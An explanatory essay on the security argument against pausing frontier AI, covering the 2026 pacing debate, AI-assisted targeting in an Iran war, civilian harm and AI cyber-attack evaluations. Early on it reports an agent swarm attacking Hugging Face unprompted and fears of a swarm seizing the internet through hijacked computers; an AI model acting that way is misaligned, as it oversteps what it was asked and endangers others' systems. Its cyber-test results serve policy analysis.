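# What a More Capable Language Model Could Do for Military Power, and How to Test Such Claims

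## What is the security argument against an AI pause?

The security argument against an AI pause is that a country which stops developing more capable AI while a rival continues gives that rival a military advantage. American defence officials have made this argument since at least May 2023, when John Sherman, then the Pentagon's chief information officer, answered a public call for a six-month pause with "No", as Demarest reported in *Pentagon won’t pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says* (2023). The argument became central to American politics in September 2026, when the head of a leading AI company asked the industry to slow down.

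On 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, gave two reasons for slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, he wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI models working on a task with software tools) had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger, and that companies could coordinate to slow down without the United States losing its lead. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him.

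Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to go further. On 23 September they presented the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause the development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. It would also permanently ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

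The administration's replies were mostly about China. President Trump told reporters at his Doonbeg resort that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He also called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China, while Chinese state media called it an American strategy to contain China (Hsiao, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, 2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital intelligence officer, said on 23 September that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", according to the trade outlet MeriTalk. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink told Politico that AI is a race the United States cannot lose, according to the Hungarian daily Népszava.

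The dispute was still unresolved in early December. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training a new model by at least six weeks, and he asked Congress to let the government halt development of models too powerful to contain. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Democratic victories in the midterm elections had made a safety law more likely, and that lawmakers were negotiating tighter controls on AI chip exports in a defence bill. Senior Chinese AI figures were not persuaded. "Development is paramount," Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, said at a forum in Hong Kong. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* adds that the fate of the AI incident channel Washington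 and Beijing announced in September was unclear.

### Models, agents and older military AI

This debate is mostly about large language models, or just "models", which are AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and can write, reason, program and use software tools. A model gets its basic abilities from pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, in which it picks up grammar, facts and programming by learning to predict the next piece of text. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

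An agent is a language model set up to carry out a task over many steps. A surrounding program passes the model's output to tools such as a search engine or a command line, feeds the results back, and repeats until the task is done or the budget runs out. The model can therefore act on a computer system and correct its own mistakes, whereas a chatbot only answers questions.

Most military AI until now has been built for one job and cannot do others. An image classifier for drone footage can label an object in a picture as a "truck" and give the label a score, but it cannot draft a supply plan. Missile guidance software compares sensor readings with a stored map or image and adjusts the missile's course. A language model can at least attempt a supply plan, a translation and a piece of code without being retrained, so an armed force can use the same commercial product in a contracting office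 and an intelligence cell. Stanley said that up to 2 million people a week use GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for frontier models. Before its launch, perhaps 80,000 people in the department had used AI.

The difference matters to the argument in two ways. First, a drone that steers itself onto a tank does not need a frontier language model, so progress in such drones is poor evidence of how much military capability a country would lose by pausing frontier models. Second, a language model's generality makes its military value hard to measure. Nobody has a number comparable to a missile's hit rate for a system that may improve many kinds of staff work a little, or one kind a great deal.

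### What a pause would stop

Here, a pause means a halt to the development of more capable models by one or more countries. Pacing means deliberately developing frontier models more slowly than possible, without stopping. Amodei distinguishes the two, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Anthropic paced its own development when it moved the pretraining of its next flagship model from November to January but let smaller-scale research continue. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), which reports the delay, nonetheless calls it a "six-week pause". The kind of law Amodei wants would combine the two, slowing development in general and including a reserve power to stop it.

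A pause can be unilateral or mutual, and Stanley's "disarmament" describes only a unilateral one, in which one side stops and the other does not. The Sanders bill would begin as a unilateral pause. It would also make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to keep anyone in the world from building superintelligence, according to the sponsors' press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

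Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads this as an objection to a pause that China does not join, and wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would accept one that included everyone. The request is fair, because the fear of being overtaken is not a reason to reject a pause that every country observes.

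Opponents reply that a mutual pause would not hold. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* notes that there were five recognised nuclear states when countries ratified the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and that four more have acquired the bomb since. It argues that American protection restrained allies more than the treaty did. A defender of treaties might reply that four is a small number for over half a century. The worry is still serious, because if one side secretly breaks a mutual pause, only the other side is pausing.

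Halting development also differs from halting use. "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," Casar said of his bill, as Scripps News reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026), though the bill would also forbid models that can help design nuclear or biological weapons, which might include some that already exist. People have used the phrase "unilateral disarmament" about both kinds of halt. A recently departed American official applied it to giving up Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds weaknesses in software and that the National Security Agency was already testing, according to the Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*. A halt to development would leave Mythos in place and only withhold its successor. Stanley's figure of 2 million weekly users likewise shows the value of existing models to the Pentagon, and a pause that spares those models would also spare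 GenAI.mil.

### The strong form and the modest form

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument its strongest form in 2024. His subject is superintelligence, a term that the Sanders bill defines as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. (Official American usage no longer helps here. Trump has told his administration to write "super intelligence" wherever it used to write "artificial intelligence", as Common Dreams reported in *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.)

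The argument is that once AI can do research better than people can, whoever owns it will have the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers working around the clock, who would make decades of military progress in a few years if put to work on weapons. Aschenbrenner compares such a gap to the 1991 Gulf War, in which he credits the American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, against tens of thousands of Iraqi dead and more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large an advantage, and that a lead of months might be enough if AI improves itself fast enough.

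Aschenbrenner extends the claim to nuclear powers. He argues that better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage them, and mass-produced interceptors would stop whatever survived. An opponent would then lose its second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. A counterforce strike, which aims to destroy nuclear weapons before their owner can use them, would then look safe to the attacker. Such a lead would be a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that one state could impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers. He concludes that no treaty on AI would be stable, because the reward for secretly breaking it would be too great.

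Aschenbrenner expects that the leading side may have to stop for something like six months at a critical moment to make its systems safe, and he wants a long lead partly to leave time for this. His argument also depends on a lead in software becoming a military advantage within one to three years. The Gulf War isn't evidence for that, because it shows only what a technological gap does once it consists of tanks, aircraft and trained crews in the field. He relies instead on a forecast of how fast automated research and robot factories would move, and he admits that unknown frictions could slow them.

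In its modest form, the argument is only that a lead in AI has military value and that a pause would shrink that lead. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would cost the United States its competitive edge over China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that it was important to stay ahead. Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026), published in the Chinese state-run Global Times, quotes both remarks from Reuters. Meink's remark is another example of the modest form.

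This version is much easier to believe, but it makes a weaker case against a pause. A small or brief advantage has to be weighed against the pause's benefits, whereas a decisive one might outweigh nearly all of them. Some critics reject even the modest version. Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap* that people who expect pacing to let China win have misread what Beijing can do. The title refers to the false American belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles.

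### Six links

Both forms move from a fact about software to a result in the world, and it helps to distinguish between tasks, operational outputs and strategic objectives. Suppose the navy of an invented country, Tarn, is blockading the main port of another, Orvia. Orvia gives a new model the task of translating and sorting intercepted radio messages, and the model does in ten minutes what took analysts six hours. With fresher reports, Orvia's coast guard sinks nine of Tarn's patrol boats a month, up from three. The sinkings are an operational output, which is something a military system produces whether or not it helps achieve the war's purpose. That purpose is the strategic objective, the political or military result Orvia wants from force, which here is an open port. But Tarn starts laying mines from fishing boats, insurers still refuse to cover merchant ships, and the port stays empty.

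For the security argument to succeed against a given pause, six things have to be true.

1. The better model does the task. Success on a public test is weak evidence for this when the real data are secret, garbled or planted by an enemy. The National Security Agency was still running tests to learn whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks, the Hindustan Times reported, relaying the New York Times. Some such networks have an air gap, a physical separation from the internet, which skill at finding software flaws does not remove by itself.

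2. The task changes an operation. If Orvia's boats are in dock for want of fuel, quicker translation sinks nothing. Counts of users measure how widely soldiers and officials have taken up a tool. They do not tell anyone whether an operation went differently because of it.

3. The operation serves a strategic objective. This is the link that broke for Orvia. It can also hold where the output looks unimpressive: one intercepted message that reveals a planned landing may be worth more than a hundred sunk boats.

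4. The gain belongs to the better model. What counts against a pause is the marginal gain, meaning what a better model adds beyond what the available ones would achieve. If last year's model sorted the messages in twelve minutes, the new one has saved Orvia two minutes and not six hours. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, argues in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* (2026) that once models are "good enough" the advantage passes to whoever deploys them faster, has the operational data and connects them to command systems. Some tasks have a threshold, though. A model either finds the flaw that opens a network or it does not, and there a slight improvement can supply the whole gain.

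5. The gain lasts against an opponent who reacts. Tarn can give up radio for couriers, or get hold of an equivalent model. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream: they learn from the outputs of American models, reuse methods that American companies have already proved, and may benefit from theft. Aschenbrenner himself expected China to steal the key methods unless American laboratories became far more secure. A brief gain can still be enough when a state uses it at once for something irreversible, and a counterforce strike is the extreme case.

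6. This particular pause would forfeit it. A six-week delay, a two-year unilateral halt and a verified mutual halt are different proposals with different costs. Much depends on absorption time, the time a military needs to turn an available technology into a working capability in the field. The Cipher Brief puts the American lead over open Chinese models at three to seven months and calls it "effectively meaningless from a military standpoint", since armed forces take years to absorb AI. ChinaTalk's analysis finds that limits on American developers' computing power would cost part of the lead but probably not all of it. A long unilateral halt is another matter, because the rival would have time both to overtake and to put what it had built into service.

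A chain like this is less likely to hold than it seems. The probability that every link holds is the product of each link's probability, given that the earlier ones hold. Six links at 90 per cent each give about 53 per cent, and six at 80 per cent give about 26 per cent. These figures are illustrative, as nobody has measured the real ones.

Defenders of the security argument have two good replies to this calculation. First, one development could strengthen several links together. If superintelligence arrived and did what Aschenbrenner expects, it would do the task, far surpass existing models and leave opponents little time to react, so doubts about those three links amount to a single doubt about superintelligence. Second, there are several routes to an advantage, through computer networks, nuclear forces, planning or new weapons, and one success might suffice. Four independent routes at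 26 per cent each would give roughly a 70 per cent chance that at least one works. However, the routes are not independent, because they all depend on the sixth link. A pause too short or too widely shared to forfeit anything on one route may well forfeit nothing on the others. How high the final probability must be to defeat the case for a pause depends on who bears the burden of proof, and even a real prospect of dominance would not settle whether racing for it is the safer course.

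## Does faster target selection win wars?

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within about a month. They chose targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, a platform built for the Pentagon by the data company Palantir, which includes Anthropic's language model Claude. Nearly nine months later, Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers, and the war was not close to a conclusive victory, as O'Connor reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

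The American military had never used a language model this way in a large war, so the campaign is the best available evidence on whether faster targeting lets a state achieve its war aims. But that evidence is hard to assess, because the details are secret and most of what the public knows about Claude's part comes from anonymous sources.

### From a satellite picture to a strike

Suppose a satellite photographs a missile launcher parked beside a warehouse on Iran's southern coast. Before anyone fires at it, staff have to spot it in the picture, identify it, locate it precisely and check that it is a lawful target. They then rank it against other targets and assign it to a unit with a suitable weapon. After the strike, somebody studies new pictures to judge whether the launcher still works. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes this sequence in its history of how the US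 Army developed Maven. Probasco writes that when staff do this work by hand, delays and errors can occur at any stage from collecting the data to granting permission to fire.

Maven speeds up nearly every step. It combines satellite images and other sensor data in one program, including data that Army fire-support staff could not easily reach before. Computer vision, the kind of AI that recognises objects in pictures, highlights the likely launcher so that an analyst does not have to search the whole image. The analyst checks it and passes it on in the same program to the people who choose targets, who can see it on a map alongside the positions of friendly forces. The system also recommends a weapon, based on stocks and each weapon's past performance against similar targets, and uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for the strike. The Guardian reported these last two functions,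 according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*. The request then goes up the chain of command for approval. After the unit has fired, analysts store their damage assessment in Maven as well.

This makes Maven a decision support system, software that gives people information and recommendations, rather than an automated weapon, which can select or attack some targets by itself. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), by a scholar and former Navy intelligence officer, classifies many military uses of AI as decision support, including some in the recent wars in the Middle East.

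### What Claude reportedly did

Official statements say very little about Claude. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, mentioned only a "variety of advanced AI tools". The Pentagon had not said exactly how it was using the model, CBS News noted when two unnamed sources confirmed its use. Central Command declined to comment for The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026), the first report on the matter, which also relied on unnamed people. (The ban in the title followed a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over how the military could use the model.)

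The Washington Post gave the fullest account, which the Turkish broadcaster A News relayed along with the number of sources for each claim. Two people familiar with the process said Maven, with Claude built in, proposed hundreds of targets, gave their exact coordinates and ranked them by importance while the United States was preparing for a possible attack. One of the Post's sources said the combination had turned weeks of planning into near-real-time decisions. The Post also reported that the system analysed the results of strikes. The Pentagon did not immediately respond to the newspaper, and Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment.

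Other accounts differ in emphasis. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026), lists Claude's uses as intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios. The Soufan Center's *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026) says only that staff "likely" reached Claude through Palantir's platforms. According to Georgia Tech's article, Maven's own algorithms pick out potential targets from satellite and other intelligence, and Claude helps planners sort the information and set priorities.

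That division is plausible, and it matters for the security argument. The Post's sources credited the combined system, so their account doesn't show what the language model added. Satellite images usually come with location data, so a model that reports a target's coordinates may only be repeating what another part of the system already had. A language model is more likely to help by sorting thousands of written reports and ranking the results. Nobody has published a comparison of Maven with and without Claude, or with an older and a newer version of Claude. The second comparison is the one relevant to a pause.

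### Twenty people and two thousand

The most quoted claim about Maven is that it lets 20 people do the work of 2,000. It comes from Probasco's study of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which refined the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. With Maven, roughly 20 people in the corps matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many regard it as the most efficient in American military history.

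Claude did not contribute to this result. Probasco and her colleagues conducted their interviews between June 2023 and February 2024 and published the study in August 2024. Reports differ on when Claude was added to Maven, with dates ranging from late 2024 to November 2025. The AI that Probasco describes in the exercises is computer vision. The Decoder nonetheless cites the figure in its article on Claude and the Iran war, where readers will easily mistake it for a measure of the language model's abilities.

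The number is an imperfect measure even of Maven's effect. The two cells operated two decades apart, and some of the saving must come from better sensors, satellites and networks. The exercises began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets, which is less demanding than an invasion. The claim is also that a small team matched a large one, so the gain is in labour. An army can put the other 1,980 people to good use, but that doesn't mean it hits better targets. Most importantly for the argument about a pause, a halt to frontier models at the start of 2024 would not have reduced the saving.

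### What 13,000 strikes achieved

The pace was highest on the first day. The American total rose from about 1,000 targets on 1 March to 10,000 on 25 March, an average of about 375 a day. O'Connor puts the total at 13,000 after one month, while The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, gives 38 days for the same total. Preparation must explain part of the first day's pace, since planners had been compiling targets before the war. A military with weeks to prepare can assemble a long list of fixed targets, such as shipyards and air bases, without much AI. Speed matters more for targets that move, such as mobile launchers.

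The campaign went well by Central Command's own measures. Israel National News' *CENTCOM chief* reported Cooper's statement on 25 March that his forces had destroyed 92 per cent of Iran's largest naval vessels, that Iranian missile and drone launches were down by more than 90 per cent, and that Iran could no longer rebuild those capabilities. The claim about rebuilding soon looked wrong. Axios' *Trump weighing limited strikes against Iran to curb Hormuz attacks* (2026) reported that by the end of August the president's aides were considering new strikes to stop Iran from restoring its radar and missile forces. In September the American military said that ballistic missiles had targeted its warships, according to *U.S. military hits 3 Iranian oil tankers*, by Vahdat, Ezzidin and Anna, which also reported that traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for Persian Gulf oil, remained low.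 In late November O'Connor described the strait as effectively blockaded. Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, had died in the first day's bombing, and his son was leading the country.

People have used an episode in July to argue that the United States ran out of things to bomb. In June the two countries had signed a memorandum that included a ceasefire, according to Güngör (2026), in *CENTCOM chief advised halt of Iran strikes due to 'exhausted' targets*. Fighting resumed in July, and American forces bombed the area around the strait for two weeks. Cooper then recommended stopping. O'Connor writes that the list of designated targets in Iran was by then "mostly exhausted". He relies on Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026), which cites two unnamed sources and makes the narrower claim that the targets of the two-week campaign had run out.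 About 20 per cent of the targets that the military had designated for Operation Epic Fury, the main campaign of the spring, had still not been struck, and Cooper mentioned striking them as a possible next step if Trump wanted to return to major combat.

Across Iran, the Americans had chosen more targets than they struck. If the 13,000 they struck were 80 per cent of the total, roughly 3,000 were left. A better model would have lengthened that list, and it's hard to see how a longer list would have helped. The military was short of things that faster target selection could not supply. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned in private that a shortage of interceptors, the missiles that shoot down incoming missiles, could hamper the defence of American forces and their allies.

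The case for a better model is stronger around the strait. Cooper thought the bombing had significantly reduced Iran's ability to attack ships, yet by late August Washington was again looking for ways to stop such attacks. Iran must have kept, hidden or rebuilt some of its weapons. A model that could find them would have added targets to a list that had run short. By analyzing intelligence better, a language model might have found the missing launchers if the Americans already had unnoticed traces of them, but it would not have found launchers that no satellite or drone had ever detected.

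Steven Feldstein, a former American deputy assistant secretary of state now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that these systems are meant to generate as many valuable targets as possible. They do not assess whether more strikes at a faster pace lead to victory. He thinks leaders confused speed and scale with winning and were then surprised by Iran. The record up to late November fits his view well, though one war can't show how much better or worse the Americans would have done with slower tools.

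CBS News reported in September 2026 on an Iran-linked attempt to use Claude against American naval forces. The attempt shows intent, but it is weak evidence of what the model could have contributed. Anthropic can cut off customers it catches misusing Claude, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It cannot cut off an opponent who downloads an open model and runs it on his own computers.

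### Errors at speed

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites the UN and Iranian officials as saying that at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12. O'Connor gives 156 dead, including 120 children. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval installation. Amnesty International found from satellite images that the building had been inside the military compound until a wall separated them between 2013 and 2016. Several news organisations have quoted American officials confirming that the United States was involved.

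AI's part in the strike is far less clear. Media reports have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but by late November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry. The public does not know whether Maven or Claude proposed the site, whether a person had entered it in a database years before, or what information the officer who approved the strike had. The wall suggests that someone's records still listed the school as part of the base, a mistake that can occur even in paper records. In 1988, long before any of this software existed, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel.

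AI may reduce the time available for catching such a mistake. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that only copies existing procedures can speed up such errors. Probasco reports that Army leaders hoped to use Maven to choose or dismiss 1,000 targets an hour. With a cell of 20 people, that would leave 72 seconds of one person's attention for each decision, which is too little time to investigate the history of a wall.

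A more capable model could also help here, for example by comparing an old database entry with a recent picture, detecting a playground and flagging the target for a second look. This is a fair argument for better models, and it applies to Minab in particular if stale records were the cause. But the military would have to want the feature, and Lewis says that armed forces rarely ask for tools to prevent civilian harm and so do not get them.

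Advocates of AI targeting often say that it makes strikes more accurate. The journalist Namir Shabibi examined that claim with the monitoring group Airwars, using American strikes in Somalia. Maven's computer vision arrived at an airbase there in December 2017, according to the reporting by Katrina Manson on which Shabibi relies in *Maven's dawn* (2026). He compared the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures:

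| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike (calculated) | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the threefold rise in deaths comes from the increase in bombing. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, which looser rules could also explain. Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which relaxed a rule that required near certainty before a strike. The study has no comparison group, such as a similar country where the rules changed but Maven was not introduced. Shabibi also could not tell which strikes had used the software, because the Pentagon keeps that secret, and he calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw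 significant conclusions. The figures therefore cannot show that Maven caused civilian deaths, but they also don't support its advocates' claim that it saved civilian lives. The AI studied was computer vision, so a language model might do better or worse.

Software can work correctly and still contribute to a wrongful death. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes such a case in Syria. During the 2019 raid against the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, the survivor, says that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and he lost an arm. The American military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Maven was right that a vehicle was there,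 but the detection did not establish who was in it or where they were going.

Mistakes can also create new enemies. In September CNN reported that AI-produced intelligence had led the United States to believe, wrongly, that a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The Americans discovered the error only after moving forces to compel an inspection, and one source said the incident nearly started a war. This account is third-hand, taken from the summary of O'Connor's article in Wattan News Agency's *هكذا خذل الذكاء الاصطناعي حرب ترمب على إيران*, and should be treated with caution. If it is accurate, the harm from one bad lead could have outweighed the benefit of thousands of good ones.

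### Was the tool at fault?

Defenders of AI targeting can argue that speed protects the side that has it. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, credits AI with cutting the time threat intelligence takes to reach a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to the Washington Institute. A crew that learns of an air-defence battery half an hour late may already be dead, so faster warnings are valuable even if the war goes badly. By late July, 18 American troops had died and 624 had been wounded, according to CNN's count of Pentagon figures, reported in The Tribune's *US top military commander recommended stopping bombing campaign around Strait of Hormuz*. Those losses are low for an operation involving more than 50,000 Americans, but Iran's weakness and American control of the air would also explain much of that. Nobody has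 published an estimate of how many lives AI saved, and relaying warnings quickly may not require a frontier model.

Defenders can also blame the war's aims. Cooper maintains that the United States achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to threaten the region. In June, Turse's *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* (2026) argued that Trump had achieved none of his stated goals. Both claims can sound reasonable because the goals kept changing. The war began as an effort to degrade Iran's missiles and destroy what was left of its nuclear programme, and by July it had become an open-ended fight over the strait, according to Axios' *With Iran ceasefire "over," Trump shifts to battle for Hormuz* (2026). Deccan Herald's *Trump willing to end war against Iran* reports that Trump at one point told aides he was willing to wind down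 the campaign with the strait still largely closed, because forcing it open would take longer than the planned four to six weeks. It would be unfair to blame a targeting system for failing to reopen the strait when its users had directed it at warships and missile factories.

Arquilla (2026) goes further in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, treating Iran as another failure of strategic bombing, with or without AI. If he is right, the limit is what air power can make an opponent do, and it long predates Maven.

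These are good defences of the tool, but they do not support the security argument against a pause. If bombing could not achieve what Washington wanted, better target selection would not have achieved it either. The more the failure was due to Washington's aims, the less reason there is to fear a rival's better targeting model in a war like this one.

Iran may be an unfair test, though, because in some wars destroying targets quickly is close to the whole objective. A state defending an island against an invasion fleet succeeds if it sinks enough ships before they land their troops, and finding those ships an hour sooner could decide the outcome. Opponents of a pause would have a stronger argument if they used that case instead of Iran. They would still need to show that the next model would save that hour when the current one would not, and that the defender has enough missiles to make use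 of it.

### Ammunition and flight schedules

Choosing targets is also only one of the jobs that set the pace of a campaign. *Beyond Targeting* (2026), a study by CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that also published Probasco's work, examines two others. These are the resupply of ammunition to Army artillery and missile units, and the joint air tasking cycle, in which planners turn a commander's priorities into a daily schedule of flights. The cycle's decades-old timetable allows 72 hours for the deliberate planning of each day's flights. An air force can divert aircraft to an urgent target, but it gains little from picking other targets in minutes if the flights that will attack them take three days to plan.

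CSET concludes that AI tools could make both processes faster and more flexible, with fewer people, and that the improvement could be as large as the one the 18th Airborne Corps achieved in targeting. This is a projection from two case studies, and nobody has yet measured such a gain in the field. The study's more useful finding for the debate over a pause is that the main obstacle is access to data, with writing the software a lesser one. Much of the information exists only in individual units, often in PowerPoint slides or spreadsheets that no other unit uses. CSET wants the Pentagon to address the bureaucratic hurdles to sharing it first.

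A more capable model would probably be better at making sense of a badly organised spreadsheet, but it could open the file only if officers and administrators agreed to share it. They could share files during a pause as easily as at any other time, and an armed force that did so might work faster afterwards with the same models.

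## Can a better model disable an opponent's computer networks?

Cyber operations are the military activity in which testers have measured the clearest benefit from a better language model. The most quoted claim about them, though, comes from a hearing rather than a published test. On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told the hearing that Anthropic's AI tool Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command. If this is literally true, a language model can break into some of the best-protected networks in the world.

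The claim became stronger as people repeated it. The Economist quoted Warner on 14 June. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems* then described the systems as the NSA's, though Warner had only said "our". Social media posts went further and said the agency had confirmed a breach, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, replied that the quotation shouldn't be read literally. He thought the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, and he regretted leaving out the caveats.

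On 23 June an unnamed American official gave the Associated Press a narrower account, which appears in KIRO 7's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together, and within hours it had identified certain vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use. The official said that Mythos could not necessarily exploit them (use them to get in) that quickly. It may have exploited them later, with help, or never. The test was a red-team exercise, in which an organisation attacks its own systems to find weaknesses (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*).

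Neither account is strong evidence. Warner named his source, but he was repeating a conversation and using it to argue for mandatory testing of new models. The correction comes from one anonymous person, and the NSA declined to comment on it. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* notes that no agency has disclosed which systems Mythos attacked or how far it got.

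The government also hasn't said whether the testers gave Mythos the source code, which makes flaws easier to find, whether it worked on live systems or copies, how much people helped it, or whether anyone was trying to stop it. These facts would change what the test means. An agency that tests its own systems can provide code, network diagrams and a working account, which the Chinese military won't give the NSA.

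The public also doesn't know how an older model would have done on the same test. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives told the administration in June that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into working attacks, but "not uniquely good". If they are right, other models could already do some of what impressed Rudd.

### Simulated networks

Better evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that publishes how it tests. It built a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called The Last Ones. The attack takes 32 steps, from looking around the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The attacker starts with a foothold in the network, and the designers planted the flaws it needs. The network has no active defenders or defensive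 software, and the test doesn't penalize a model for setting off alarms, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, was the first model to finish the 32-step simulation. Within a month, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished it, in 2 of 10 runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later raised that count to 3 and reported that an updated version of Mythos Preview had solved a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment. By the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 could complete nearly all 32 steps on average, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

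AISI needed a harder test, so it spent five months building a network called Zero Energy, which it predicted no model released in 2026 would break. On 1 December it announced that two models had broken it, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports.

| Model | Simulated network | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | none (16 of 32 steps on average) |
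| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, updated | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, updated | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

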